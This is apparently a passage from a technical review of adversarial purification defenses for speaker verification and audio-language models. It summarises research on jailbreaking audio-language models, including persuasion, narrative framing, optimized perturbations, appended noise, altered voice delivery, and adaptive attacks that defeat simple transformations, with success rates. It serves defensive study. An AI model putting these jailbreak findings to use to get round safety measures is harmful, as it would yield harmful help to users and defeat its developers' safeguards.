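Wu and colleagues suggested distillation and faster sampling as ways to speed up AudioPure. Distillation trains a new network to reproduce in a few passes what a diffusion model does in many. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) applies this to images, using consistency models, which normally generate an image in two to four passes. This would save a lot of time for a purifier such as DiffPure, which makes about 100 passes, but far less for AudioPure. By Wu and colleagues' timings, a one-pass version of the three-step purifier would save about 0.46 seconds, and the one-step purifier already makes a single pass.

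Faster sampling uses the same network but skips some of the denoising steps. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by adding the same amount of noise each time and removing it in fewer passes.

| Network passes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85.9 | 47.3 |
| 50 | 85.5 | 46.8 |
| 20 | 81.5 | 45.2 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 36.7 |
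| 5 | 49.5 | 21.8 |

Cutting the steps from 100 to 20 reduces robustness only slightly, but with five the purifier ruins many clean images. The paper suggests that fewer steps also leave less randomness for the attacker to overcome. AudioPure adds very little noise to begin with, so it has no steps to skip and avoids the damage that skipping does to clean inputs.

### Noise alone against the full purifier

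Bai and colleagues tested whether AudioPure needs its denoiser. They used 4,000 trials from VoxCeleb1, half with matching speakers and half with impostors, and ECAPA-TDNN, a common verification network. A 50-step MI-FGSM attack computed without the purifier raised the EER from 1.25% to 69.35%. They then compared the full AudioPure with a version that stops after adding the noise, and the table gives the EERs in percent.

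| n* | Noise added | Clean, full | Clean, noise only | Attacked, full | Attacked, noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 2.90 | 2.80 | 3.85 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 0.0173 | 4.35 | 4.15 | 4.70 | 4.90 |
| 3 | 0.0245 | 6.40 | 5.70 | 7.00 | 5.95 |

The noise-only version has an RTF of 0.007 at every setting, about a tenth of the full purifier's at one step. The two perform about equally well at one and two steps. The 0.20-point gap at one step is about four trials in each group of 2,000. Bai and colleagues also tested plain Gaussian noise of 0.01, which is nearly the same as the noise-only version at one step, and got 3.80% instead of 4.05%. This 0.25-point difference between two measurements of practically the same defense is larger than the gap between the full purifier and its noise-only version at one step.

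In a control using the forward formula without its noise, the EER stayed at 69.35%. This was expected, since without noise one step of the formula only lowers the volume by 0.005%.

They concluded that most of the robustness comes from the noise, but two details of the test weaken this as a general claim about denoising.

The choice of denoiser may explain why denoising did harm at three steps, raising the EER on clean speech from 5.70% to 6.40%. Bai and colleagues used AudioPure's released model, which is probably the DiffWave trained on one-second clips of spoken digits. That model would have learned little about the voices of celebrities in interviews.

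The other concerns the last reverse step. Ho and colleagues add no noise there, but the formula in Wu and colleagues' paper adds noise with variance β_1, or a standard deviation of 0.01. If the released code follows the formula, one-step AudioPure adds noise, removes its estimate of that noise, and then adds the same amount again. The verifier would receive noisy speech either way.

The sound quality measurements fit this explanation. On attacked recordings, AudioPure's output had a PESQ score of 1.442 and a signal-to-distortion ratio of 12.49 dB, compared with 1.437 and 12.42 dB for plain noise. A denoiser that produced clean output should have scored much higher than plain noise on both measures.

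Equal noisiness doesn't prove the denoiser did nothing, because a perfect denoiser followed by fresh noise would sound the same. But if this denoiser had removed the perturbation, the EER under attack should have dropped to about 2.9%, the EER for clean speech with this much noise. The EER was actually 3.85%, so the denoiser removed little of whatever effect the attack still had.

### Learning which noise to add

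If noise does most of the work, a defender might do better with noise chosen for the task. Bai and colleagues trained a network for this, the positive-incentive noise predictor (PnP). "Positive-incentive" noise is noise that makes the outcome of a task more certain instead of less. The network looks at the incoming recording x and produces a pattern u(x), scaled to a fixed size. The purifier mixes this pattern with ordinary Gaussian noise z:

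v = λ × u(x) + √(1 − λ²) × z

With λ = 0.7, a little under half the weight in terms of power goes to the learned pattern. The main version, PnP-Diff, then combines v with the recording as in the forward step of a diffusion model:

x̂ = √ᾱ_n × x + √(1 − ᾱ_n) × v

A simpler version, PnP-Gaussian, just adds v to the recording.

For training, Bai and colleagues attacked VoxCeleb1 recordings with PGD and passed both the clean and the attacked version of each through the network. The loss is

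max(0, m − s(x, x̂)) + max(0, m − s(x, x̂_adv)) + γ × (energy of the added noise)

Here x is the clean recording, x̂ and x̂_adv are the purified clean and attacked versions, and s is the verifier's similarity score. With m = 0.9, the first two terms push both purified versions to score at least 0.9 against the original. The third term keeps the noise from growing too large. The verifier's weights don't change.

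The paper derives this loss from an information-theoretic definition of positive-incentive noise, but replaces the quantities in that definition, which are hard to estimate, with similarity scores. The network is therefore trained to make purified speech match the original speaker, as measured by one particular verifier. u(x) need not resemble noise, and could partly cancel the perturbation, as a denoiser would, or strengthen features that the verifier relies on.

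The results suggest that the learned pattern does something like this. PnP-Diff uses a steeper noise schedule than AudioPure, and its two-step version, PnP-Diff-2, has a noise level of about 0.035. The random part of this noise alone is about 0.025, as much as AudioPure adds in three steps. Plain noise at that level gave an EER of 5.70% on clean speech, whereas PnP-Diff-2 gives 2.40%.

### Comparing the purifiers

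The next table compares the purifiers on the same verifier. "Attacked" is the EER in percent after 50 steps of MI-FGSM, and the FAKEBOB column gives the success rate of the black-box attack in percent. PESQ scores are for attacked recordings after purification, and RTFs are for an L40S GPU.

| Purifier | Clean | Attacked | FAKEBOB | RTF | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 69.35 | 76.60 | – | 3.78 |
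| DAP | 1.65 | 28.15 | 6.40 | 0.072 | – |
| AudioPure, one step | 2.90 | 3.85 | 2.87 | 0.050 | 1.44 |
| AudioPure with SSNI | 2.95 | 4.05 | 3.20 | 1.085 | – |
| Noise, 0.005 | 2.20 | 4.75 | 4.07 | 0.006 | – |
| Noise, 0.01 | 2.95 | 3.80 | 3.13 | 0.006 | 1.44 |
| Noise, 0.02 | 4.35 | 5.30 | 2.53 | 0.006 | – |
| SpeechTokenizer | 2.50 | 9.85 | 5.67 | 0.018 | 1.99 |
| DAC | 1.70 | 18.85 | 3.33 | 0.017 | – |
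| AcademiCodec | 5.35 | 8.65 | 2.40 | 0.017 | – |
| PnP-Gaussian | 4.30 | 6.70 | 3.07 | 0.014 | 1.06 |
| PnP-Diff | 1.75 | 4.45 | 3.40 | 0.014 | 1.61 |
| PnP-Diff-2 | 2.40 | 4.10 | 2.40 | 0.014 | 1.17 |
| PnP-Diff with AudioPure's denoiser | 1.80 | 4.35 | 3.07 | 0.091 | 1.62 |
| PnP-Diff with its own denoiser | 2.35 | 5.45 | 4.27 | 0.017 | 3.59 |

Against these attackers, who don't know about the purifier, plain noise is hard to beat. At 0.01, it has the lowest EER under MI-FGSM, though by a negligible margin, and it takes almost no time. PnP-Diff's main advantage is that it harms honest users less, with an EER of 1.75% on clean speech compared with 2.95% for plain noise.

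Choosing the noise level for each recording, as SSNI does, gives AudioPure no benefit. It also makes the purifier slower than real time and would add 5.4 seconds of delay to a five-second request.

Among the codecs, DAC preserves clean speech almost as well as DAP but lets much of the attack through, while AcademiCodec stops more of the attack but raises the EER on clean speech to 5.35%. All three codecs do worse against MI-FGSM than adding noise of 0.01 does, and they take longer.

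Adding noise makes a recording less pleasant to listen to and harder to transcribe. Bai and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe attacked recordings, with and without purification, and compared the transcripts with those of the clean originals. The WER was 4.7% without a purifier, 6.2% with PnP-Diff, 8.5% with noise of 0.01, 8.6% with AudioPure and 23.7% with PnP-Gaussian.

Bai and colleagues largely repaired the sound by training a second DiffWave to remove the noise that PnP-Diff adds. This denoiser raised the PESQ score from 1.61 to 3.59, close to the 3.78 of the attacked recordings before purification. AudioPure's denoiser, which had learned to remove Gaussian noise, barely improved on 1.61. The second DiffWave also weakened the defence somewhat, raising the EER under attack from 4.45% to 5.45%. On clean audiobook speech, Whisper's WER was higher with the denoiser (4.8%) than without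 it (3.1%).

This denoiser also removes noise quickly, adding 0.003 to the RTF. One step of AudioPure adds about 0.044, although both use a form of DiffWave. Much of AudioPure's delay must therefore come from its network's size or how its code runs, and engineers could probably reduce it.

Unlike AudioPure, PnP-Diff requires attacked recordings and access to a verifier for training. But it doesn't need retraining for every verifier. The network trained with ECAPA-TDNN also protected three other verifiers against attacks built separately for each. Their EERs under attack fell from between 57% and 70% to 2.90%, 0.70% and 0.70%.

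The change each purifier causes in the verifier's score can also help detect attacks. With false alarms limited to 1%, PnP-Diff detected 96.6% of recordings attacked with PGD, SpeechTokenizer 96.0%, AudioPure 94.8% and plain noise 94.6%. Here too, plain noise was within about two points of the best method.

### When the attacker knows the purifier

The results differ under Bai and colleagues' adaptive attack, which also runs for 50 steps of MI-FGSM. The last column of the table gives the EER for the same adaptive recordings with the purifier removed.

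| Purifier | Attack ignores purifier | Adaptive attack | Purifier removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0.01 | 3.80 | 41.60 | 2.40 |
| AudioPure, one step | 3.85 | 10.40 | 8.60 |
| PnP-Gaussian | 6.70 | 53.30 | 1.20 |
| PnP-Diff | 4.45 | 11.15 | 14.60 |
| PnP-Diff-2 | 4.10 | 9.35 | 2.70 |
| PnP-Diff with AudioPure's denoiser | 4.35 | 11.95 | 14.60 |
| PnP-Diff with its own denoiser | 5.45 | 20.60 | 5.10 |

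Plain noise and one-step AudioPure add the same amount of noise at the start and perform similarly when the attacker ignores the defense. Under the adaptive attack, the EER with plain noise is four times as high as with AudioPure. The claim that noise provides most of the robustness therefore holds only for attackers who ignore the defense. Something in AudioPure other than the initial noise makes a large difference against adaptive attackers.

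The denoiser could provide real protection. It shrinks patterns that don't resemble speech, so it may remove perturbations that still work after noise is added. The non-adaptive test could easily have missed this because noise alone had already brought the EER down to within about a point of its value on clean speech, which left the denoiser little to improve.

Alternatively, the denoiser may only make good perturbations harder to find. With plain noise, the gradient passes through the purifier unchanged because the added noise doesn't depend on the recording. In AudioPure, the gradient must also pass through a deep network whose behavior depends on the noise drawn in that run.

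The attack did little to average out this randomness. Bai and colleagues don't mention EOT, so the attacker apparently used one random draw per step. MI-FGSM's momentum partly compensates because, at their setting, it adds up the gradients of all earlier steps and so averages over many draws. But these gradients come from different points on the attack's path. On images, averaging within each step makes the attack considerably stronger. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, using ten draws per step instead of one lowered DiffPure's accuracy under a 20-step attack from 69.0% to 56.0%. With 200 steps and 20 draws per step, accuracy was 48.9%.

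The gradients may also have been inaccurate. Wu and colleagues' attack code computes them with the adjoint method, which is poorly suited to a purifier with so few steps. Bai and colleagues don't say which method they used for AudioPure.

The other rows of the table are inconclusive. AudioPure's denoiser didn't help when it followed PnP-Diff, where the EER was 11.95% with it and 11.15% without. PnP-Diff's own denoiser was worse, raising the EER to 20.60%. Both results count against the idea that denoising protects in general. However, PnP-Gaussian also sends the gradient through a deep network, and the attack succeeded against it more than against any other purifier, so a network in the path is evidently not enough to stop the attacker.

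Poor gradients seem likely to explain a good part of AudioPure's advantage, because the same denoiser showed no benefit anywhere else in the study and DiffPure's robustness fell sharply under better attacks. But no published experiment separates the two explanations for speech.

### Experiments that would decide

The experiment that needs the least compute would reuse existing recordings. Bai and colleagues have a set of attacked recordings that give an EER of 41.60% with plain noise. They could run these through AudioPure, which takes one forward pass per recording and no gradients. If the EER stayed near 40%, perturbations that defeat AudioPure would exist within the same budget, and the 10.40% would only mean that the attack had failed to find them. A low EER would be weaker evidence, because an attacker could still look for perturbations that survive both the noise and the denoiser.

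A more thorough test would repeat the adaptive attack with direct backpropagation and EOT, increase the number of draws per step until the EER stopped rising, and score the results with fresh noise. If the EER for AudioPure rose toward that for plain noise, AudioPure's advantage would have come from the weak attack. If it leveled off far below, the advantage would have come from the denoiser. With 50 steps and 20 draws per step, the attack would take about 18 minutes for an eight-second recording on an L40S, assuming that a forward and backward pass together take three times as long as a forward pass. Running a tenth of the 4,000 trials would take about five days on one card.

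The third option is to let the attacker know the random draws in advance. Yuezhang and Wei did this for images by using the same draws in the attack and the test. On CIFAR-10, their diffusion purifier's accuracy was 71.9% under ordinary PGD and 59.3% with EOT, but only 23.7% when the attacker knew the draws. Perturbations found for two different sets of draws were almost uncorrelated (0.08). The purifier's own contribution grew with the amount of noise it used. With known draws, accuracy was 0.1% at 10 steps of noise, 8.6% at 50 and 35.3% at 150.

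These step counts can't be applied to AudioPure, because the effect depends on how large the noise is relative to the attack. DiffPure's usual 100 steps add noise about five times as large as the biggest change the attacker can make to one pixel value. In Bai and colleagues' test, one step of AudioPure adds noise eleven times as large as the biggest change the attacker can make to one waveform sample. The image results therefore don't rule out a real contribution from the denoiser.

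For speech, giving the attacker the random draws would allow an unusually clear comparison between plain noise and AudioPure. Plain noise would become a fixed sound that the attacker could account for exactly, so it should offer little protection, and the EER should return to somewhere near 69%. Any robustness AudioPure kept under the same conditions would have to come from its denoiser.

Such a test would measure the denoiser's contribution but understate the security of the whole system. An attacker who can't predict the noise has to find one perturbation that works for most draws, which is harder than finding one for known draws, however good the gradients are. Yuezhang and Wei call the protection that disappears with known draws gradient masking, but that term suggests the protection is an illusion. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* points out that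 the draws could become known if the attacker learned the seed of the random number generator. A defender can prevent this by drawing the noise from a secure source.

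## Purification in front of audio-language models

The systems protected so far choose a label, transcribe a sentence or compare two voices. An audio-language model writes free text, and attackers often try to jailbreak it, which means getting a reply it should have refused. Nobody appears to have published a test of a diffusion or vocoder purifier against these jailbreaks. The closest evidence is a small test of a neural codec, a conventional noise reducer and simple transformations such as adding noise, so most conclusions about generative purifiers for audio-language models are inferences.

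### Many replies count as harmful

To make a speech recognizer output a chosen phrase, an attacker has to get every word right, so a purifier can stop the attack by changing a single word. A jailbreak of an audio-language model succeeds with any reply that gives real help with a harmful request, whatever the wording, so a perturbation that the purifier has weakened but not removed may still work. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) argues that weakened perturbations can still change a reply because these models have a very large range of possible inputs and outputs.

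Scoring is also harder. Most researchers ask a second language model to judge each reply, while others search the reply for set phrases. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) used phrase matching but warned that it may count irrelevant or meaningless replies as safe. A purifier that made every recording unintelligible would score almost perfectly on this test. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of how well the model still answers ordinary questions.

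Even a perfect purifier can only recover the original request from the attacked recording, and the model may comply with that too. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a jailbreak benchmark, tested 12 models on spoken requests for harmful help with no attack added. The models complied 22.1% of the time on average, from 3.3% for GPT-4o-Audio to 58.9% for LLaMA-Omni, a small open model. Undoing an attack on LLaMA-Omni would therefore still leave a harmful reply more than half the time, whereas a good digit classifier would return to the right digit.

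Free text also complicates randomized smoothing because, as with long transcripts, there may be no majority reply. A defender could have a judge sort the replies into refusals and compliant answers, but the certificate would then cover only the judge's verdict. *SmoothGuard* (2025) takes a related approach but offers no certificate. It adds Gaussian noise to several copies of an input, groups the model's replies by meaning, and filters out those that an attack seems to have influenced. The method is meant for both images and audio, but the paper leaves audio benchmarks to future work. Its best noise range was 0.1 to 0.2, which is unlikely to suit speech, because on a waveform scaled from −1 to 1, noise of 0.1 is 3 dB louder than speech at a level of 0.07.

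### Music and other sounds

People can ask an audio-language model to name an instrument, describe a street scene or say whether a caller sounds upset. AudioPure's denoiser was trained on spoken digits, and most later purifiers were also trained only on speech. In the Gaussian toy model, the denoiser shrinks the input in directions where its training data had little energy. Much of a cymbal crash would lie in such directions, so a speech-trained purifier would probably remove a good part of it.

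Training the purifier on all kinds of sound would reduce this damage but could weaken the defense, because an attacker would have more ways to build a perturbation that the purifier treats as natural sound and keeps.

*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* notes that purifiers designed to keep speech intelligible may not suit a detector that relies on subtler cues. An audio-language model also needs such cues to answer a question about a speaker's mood.

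Djanibekov and colleagues measured this kind of degradation by placing a conventional noise reducer in front of Qwen2-Audio, an open audio-language model. They used AIR-Bench Chat, a set of open-ended questions about speech, music and other audio, and had a language model rate the answers from 1 to 10. The average rating fell from 6.77 to 6.28. On clean audiobook speech, the word error rate rose from 2.6% to 3.4%. The ratings don't separate music from speech, so they can't show which had the larger drop.

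Some jailbreaks combine speech with other audio. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Mitigation with SALMONN-Guard* (2025) reports that these attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.4% of the time, compared with 13.4% and 23.0% for two earlier kinds of audio jailbreak. A speech purifier that suppresses the background might weaken a combined attack, or it might make the spoken request easier to hear. The paper's own defense is a guard model that evaluates the content of the audio.

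### When the attack is in the words

A purifier moves its input toward natural speech. Suppose that someone asks for harmful help in an ordinary voice and supports the request with a persuasive argument or a fictional story. The recording is natural speech already and contains no perturbation for the purifier to remove. The argument against relying on purification here has three steps:

1. The attack works because of what the speaker says.
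2. A purifier that does its job keeps what the speaker says.
3. The attack therefore works about as well on the purified recording.

Because the attack is in the words, a purifier that preserves the words more faithfully also preserves the attack more faithfully. It could stop the attack only by garbling the words, which would garble honest requests too, because nothing in the sound distinguishes the two.

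The first step has good support. In an early version of their benchmark, Peng and colleagues presented the same persuasive requests to 12 models as text and as synthetic speech. The requests succeeded 95.2% of the time as text and 93.3% as speech. Both figures are high partly because a request counted as successful if any of 40 persuasion techniques worked, but the small gap between them suggests that the requests succeed mainly because of their wording.

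*Now You Hear Me* (2026) separates the effect of the words from the effect of the delivery. It embeds harmful requests in narratives and presents them as text, in neutral speech and in a deliberately styled voice. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Form of the request | GPT-4o Realtime | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 44.4 | 86.1 | 98.8 |
| Neutral speech | 48.6 | 88.0 | 80.3 |
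| Styled speech | 57.9 | 88.7 | 84.6 |

The most drastic purifier would transcribe each recording and have a synthetic voice read the transcript aloud. This would remove every perturbation that didn't change the transcript, along with all tone and emotion. The row for neutral speech gives a rough idea of what such a purifier could achieve. The narrative would still succeed nearly half the time on GPT-4o Realtime and at least 80% of the time on the other two models.

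Qwen2.5-Omni is the only model on which spoken attacks succeeded less often than text attacks, and better safety explains little of the difference. The model actually refused in only 13.1% of the failed spoken attempts. In the rest, it stopped too early, repeated itself or did both. A purifier that made speech harder for a model to process could lower the attack success rate in the same way, without making the model more likely to refuse.

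These experiments mostly use synthetic speech, which a purifier might treat as unnatural and change, but the difference between synthetic and human voices seems to matter little. When Peng and colleagues had six people record the plain harmful requests, the average success rate was 21.5%, compared with 22.1% for the synthetic versions.

Research on the models' internals also suggests that their problem isn't a lack of clean audio. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that during successful jailbreaks, signs of the risk were still detectable in the middle layers of audio-language models but didn't lead to a refusal in the later ones. Their defense therefore uses a detector in the middle layers to switch on added safety components in later layers. Across six models and three sets of jailbreaks, it cut the average rate of unsafe replies from 17.9% to 0.4%.

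### Simple transformations as a yardstick

The best available measurements of input cleaning come from the comparison tests for ALMGuard. ALMGuard isn't a purifier. It adds a fixed pattern to the mel spectrogram, which Jin and colleagues optimized to make the model refuse harmful requests. For comparison, they tried three simple transformations:

- adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01
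- smoothing, which averages neighboring samples
- downsampling from 16,000 to 14,000 samples a second, then converting back

Jin and colleagues took the requests from AdvBench, a standard list of 520 harmful prompts, and converted them to speech. The targets were four open models released in 2024 and 2025: Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni, Lyra-Base and Qwen2.5-Omni. The table gives the average success rate over the four models, in percent. The attackers didn't take the defenses into account.

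| Attack | No defense | Noise | Smoothing | Downsampling | ALMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise appended to the request | 53.5 | 15.0 | 18.4 | 21.5 | 4.6 |
| Small perturbation throughout | 68.5 | 22.4 | 36.9 | 41.3 | 7.8 |
| Optimized sound before the request | 29.3 | 15.4 | 20.5 | 11.1 | 1.9 |
| Request reworded by a language model | 39.1 | 35.5 | 34.1 | 35.9 | 26.3 |
| Examples of harmful answers first | 18.3 | 21.2 | 17.7 | 17.5 | 10.9 |
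| Spoken persuasion | 41.2 | 42.9 | 42.8 | 42.6 | 36.0 |

The results fit the argument about words. Every transformation considerably weakens the first three attacks, which depend on optimized sound, but makes little difference to the last three, which depend on words. Spoken persuasion succeeds slightly more often with each transformation, but this could easily be chance, since the test used only 145 persuasive prompts per model.

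Two text-prompt defenses did better against the attacks that depend on words. One reminds the model to behave responsibly, and the other shows it examples of refusals. The refusal examples cut the success rate to 32.4% for spoken persuasion and to 2.3% for the attack that opens with harmful answers.

### Why a little noise goes so far

Noise had a surprisingly strong effect on the small perturbation, given that the perturbation was larger than the noise. The attacker could change each sample by up to 0.03, three times the standard deviation of the noise. By contrast, AudioPure failed completely under adaptive attack once the perturbation was somewhat larger than the noise AudioPure added. The attack on the audio-language models was evidently fragile, as one might expect of an attack optimized without accounting for any defense.

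Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, measured this fragility on Qwen2-Audio. The same type of perturbation, with a limit of 0.01, raised the success rate on the AdvBench requests from 0.8% to 76.7%. They then divided the perturbation into eight frequency bands and removed one at a time. Removing the highest band cut the success rate to 5.4%. When they divided the spectrum in other ways, removing any one of several bands could weaken the attack about as much, so the attack seems to need most of its perturbation intact.

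They also re-optimized the perturbation for 20 requests while restricting the frequencies it could use. Perturbations confined to one or two of the tested bands succeeded at most 40% of the time. Those confined to a random selection of about half the frequency components succeeded 86% of the time on average. Removing part of a perturbation can therefore stop an attacker who didn't expect the loss but fail to stop one who optimized for it.

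This is indirect evidence about purifiers, because Chen, Kim and colleagues filtered only the perturbation and left the speech untouched. A purifier receives the two already mixed, so it has to change the speech as well, and it may leave some of the perturbation in every band.

When Chen, Kim and colleagues used 16 bands of equal energy, removing only the sound between 7,520 and 7,960 Hz cut the attack's success rate to 10%. They consider this result unresolved because they had no matched control. A vocoder whose mel spectrogram stops at 7,600 Hz would lose most of that band. But audio-language models usually start from a mel spectrogram too, so a faithful vocoder could pass on the rest of the perturbation almost unchanged.

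### Differences between models and adaptive attacks

The results differ widely across the four models. Adding noise cut the success rate of the appended-noise attack from 86.4% to 3.7% on Qwen2-Audio, but only from 78.1% to 54.8% on LLaMA-Omni. On the other two models, at most 1.4% of attacks still succeeded. LLaMA-Omni therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of the remaining four-model average of 15.0%.

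LLaMA-Omni's tendency to comply with plain requests probably explains this better than any weakness of added noise. With noise, smoothing or downsampling, the appended-noise and small-perturbation attacks all succeeded between 53.5% and 56.5% of the time on this model. Such similar rates suggest that each transformation removed most of the attack's effect, so the model responded much as it would to the plain request. Peng and colleagues measured a similar compliance rate for plain requests, 58.9%, though with a different selection of requests and a different judge. If this explanation is right, a diffusion purifier wouldn't do much better on LLaMA-Omni.

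Jin and colleagues also ran an adaptive version of the appended-noise attack on LLaMA-Omni, optimizing it with each defense in place. It succeeded more than 70% of the time against every comparison defense, including the two text prompts, and about 66% of the time against ALMGuard. Optimizing through a transformation such as smoothing made the attack stronger, perhaps because the resulting noise was more robust to small changes.

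The adaptive attack regained most of the success rate that the transformations had removed. But a defense can do little for LLaMA-Omni, since the model seems to comply with over half of harmful requests anyway. The same test would be more informative on Qwen2-Audio, where only 3.7% of attacks had succeeded after noise was added.

Noise can also worsen performance for honest users, depending on the model. On Qwen2-Audio, it raised the word error rate from 6.9% to 12.1% and lowered the average rating for open-ended questions from 6.25 to 5.65. Qwen2.5-Omni's rating was 7.26 without noise and 7.27 with it. If newer models generally tolerate noise this well, a denoiser that makes the speech sound clean again is less useful, although it might still help against adaptive attacks.

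### A direct test of a codec

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) tested a neural codec in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. They optimized a clip of noise that made Qwen2-Audio output the wake phrase "Hey Qwen", even after a laptop had played the clip aloud and a phone had recorded it. They then passed both the original file and the phone recording through EnCodec at five bandwidths. The table gives the attack's success rates in percent.

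| Kilobits a second | No codec | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Phone recording | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Resynthesis stopped the attack completely in nine of the ten codec tests. The exception was EnCodec at its highest bandwidth, where it uses all 32 codebooks and so reproduces the most detail, including the detail of an attack.

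However, the test used only one model, one target phrase and one noise clip in two versions. Earlier in the paper, Sadasivan and colleagues generated ten replies for each test. If they did the same here, the 50% is five replies out of ten, and zero out of ten is compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. The test also measures how reliably one clip works rather than what share of attacks a codec would stop.

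Sadasivan and colleagues didn't optimize the clip against EnCodec, and they expect that an attacker who knows about such a defense could adapt. The task also favored the codec. The attack counted as successful only if it elicited the exact phrase, which is much harder than eliciting an arbitrary harmful reply. The clip also contained no speech, so the test doesn't show whether the codec would have kept a user's request clear.

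*AudioJailbreak* and *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) both found that other attacks on audio-language models can survive lossy compression.

Less is known about other kinds of degradation. *I am bad* (Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025), a study of audio jailbreaks, found that degrading the audio didn't reliably weaken them.

### Noise reduction and denoised activations

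Conventional noise reduction gave mixed results. Sadasivan and colleagues tried spectral gating, which suppresses sound that falls below a threshold in each frequency band. Even at full strength, it stopped only the phone recording, and the original "Hey Qwen" file still worked 70% of the time. In Djanibekov and colleagues' tests, a noise reducer from the same developer raised the share of attacked requests that received a safe reply from 20.5% to 99.2%.

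Differences between the attacks probably explain much of this gap. Sadasivan and colleagues built their clip to survive playback over the air, whereas Djanibekov and colleagues used a standard PGD perturbation without that preparation. The 99.2% may also include some meaningless replies, since their phrase matching can count those as safe. Answer quality on ordinary questions dropped only moderately, so garbling is unlikely to account for most of the 99.2%.

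SPIRIT's main proposal is activation patching, which uses cleaned audio without making it the model's only input. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on the incoming recording and on a cleaned copy.
2. Find the internal units whose activity changes most under attack.
3. Replace the activity of those units with their values from the cleaned copy.

The rest of the model still works from the original recording, so patching should do less harm to music and other sounds. With 5% of the language model's units patched, the average rating for open-ended questions was 6.80, about the same as the 6.77 with no defense. Passing the denoised audio directly to the model gave 6.28.

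To measure safety, however, Djanibekov and colleagues took the replacement values from the original clean recording, which a real defender would not have. They used denoised audio only when measuring answer quality. The reported robustness of up to 99% is therefore what patching could achieve with a perfect purifier, while the quality scores show how patching affects answers with an ordinary one. A test of both safety and quality with a real diffusion purifier or codec would be useful. Patching also takes about three times the usual computation, plus the computation for noise reduction.

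### Altered delivery and broader evaluations

Two broad evaluations of defenses do not test purification. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes it in its survey, but both examples add Gaussian noise. Its experiments test only a guard model, which screens incoming audio, and a defensive prompt. The 2026 version of JALMBench tests three defensive prompts and two filters on the model's output. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes defensive work in this field as nascent.

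Feng and colleagues tested attacks that change how a request sounds without optimizing the waveform. They varied the language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed of the voice, and counted an attack as successful if any version of the request worked. The average success rate over ten open models was 45.8%, compared with 7.1% for the plain requests. The guard model only reduced this to 44.1%. The defensive prompt reduced it to 9.8%, but raised the share of harmless requests that the models refused from 17.1% to 46.1%.

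A purifier would probably do little against these attacks, because an angry voice or an unusual accent is natural speech that a good purifier should preserve. Vocoders and codecs are also meant to keep the speaker's pitch and pace. A purifier could convert every voice to the same neutral delivery, but that would remove the tone and emotion that honest users may want the model to respond to.

Much of this attack's strength seems to come from repeated attempts. In Peng and colleagues' tests, changing only the gender or English accent of the voice moved the average success rate from 22.1% to at most 24.5%. A purifier that draws new noise on each run might even slightly help an attacker who keeps trying, because the model would receive a different version of the audio each time.

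Feng and colleagues also tried ordinary audio edits, such as pitch changes, added noise, echo and codec conversion. For 22.3% of requests, at least one edited version succeeded. A purifier might remove some of the noise or echo. But codec conversion was one of the attacker's edits, so passing audio through a codec doesn't necessarily make a model safer.

Defenses that examine meaning are more promising against attacks that depend on words. In Feng and colleagues' tests, placing the request inside a story succeeded 37.6% of the time with no defense, 16.2% with the guard model and 9.7% with the defensive prompt. Persuasion was harder to stop in JALMBench, where the best defensive prompt reduced its success rate from 90.4% to 57.2%.

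The table shows the expected effect of purification on four types of attack. "Measured" marks results from experiments on audio-language models, and "inferred" marks conclusions drawn from other speech systems, image models or the arguments above.

| Attack | If the attacker ignores the purifier | If the attacker adapts to it |
|---|---|---|
| Small perturbation | Added noise cuts average success from 68.5% to 22.4% (measured). Diffusion purifiers and codecs should also help considerably, vocoders less reliably (inferred). | Much of the protection is likely to disappear (inferred). |
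| Appended noise | Added noise cuts average success from 53.5% to 15.0% (measured). EnCodec stopped one stand-alone noise clip at 12 kilobits a second or less (measured). Diffusion purifiers should also help (inferred). | Simple transformations leave success above 70% on LLaMA-Omni (measured). Generative purifiers may make the attack harder but are unlikely to stop it (inferred). |
| Altered delivery | Little effect on natural voices, and some effect on added noise or echo (inferred). | Little effect, since the attacker can keep trying new versions (inferred). |
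| Spoken argument | Added noise has no clear effect, with average success at 41.2% before and 42.9% after (measured). Generative purifiers should have none unless they damage the words (inferred). | No effect, and the attacker has no need to adapt (inferred). |
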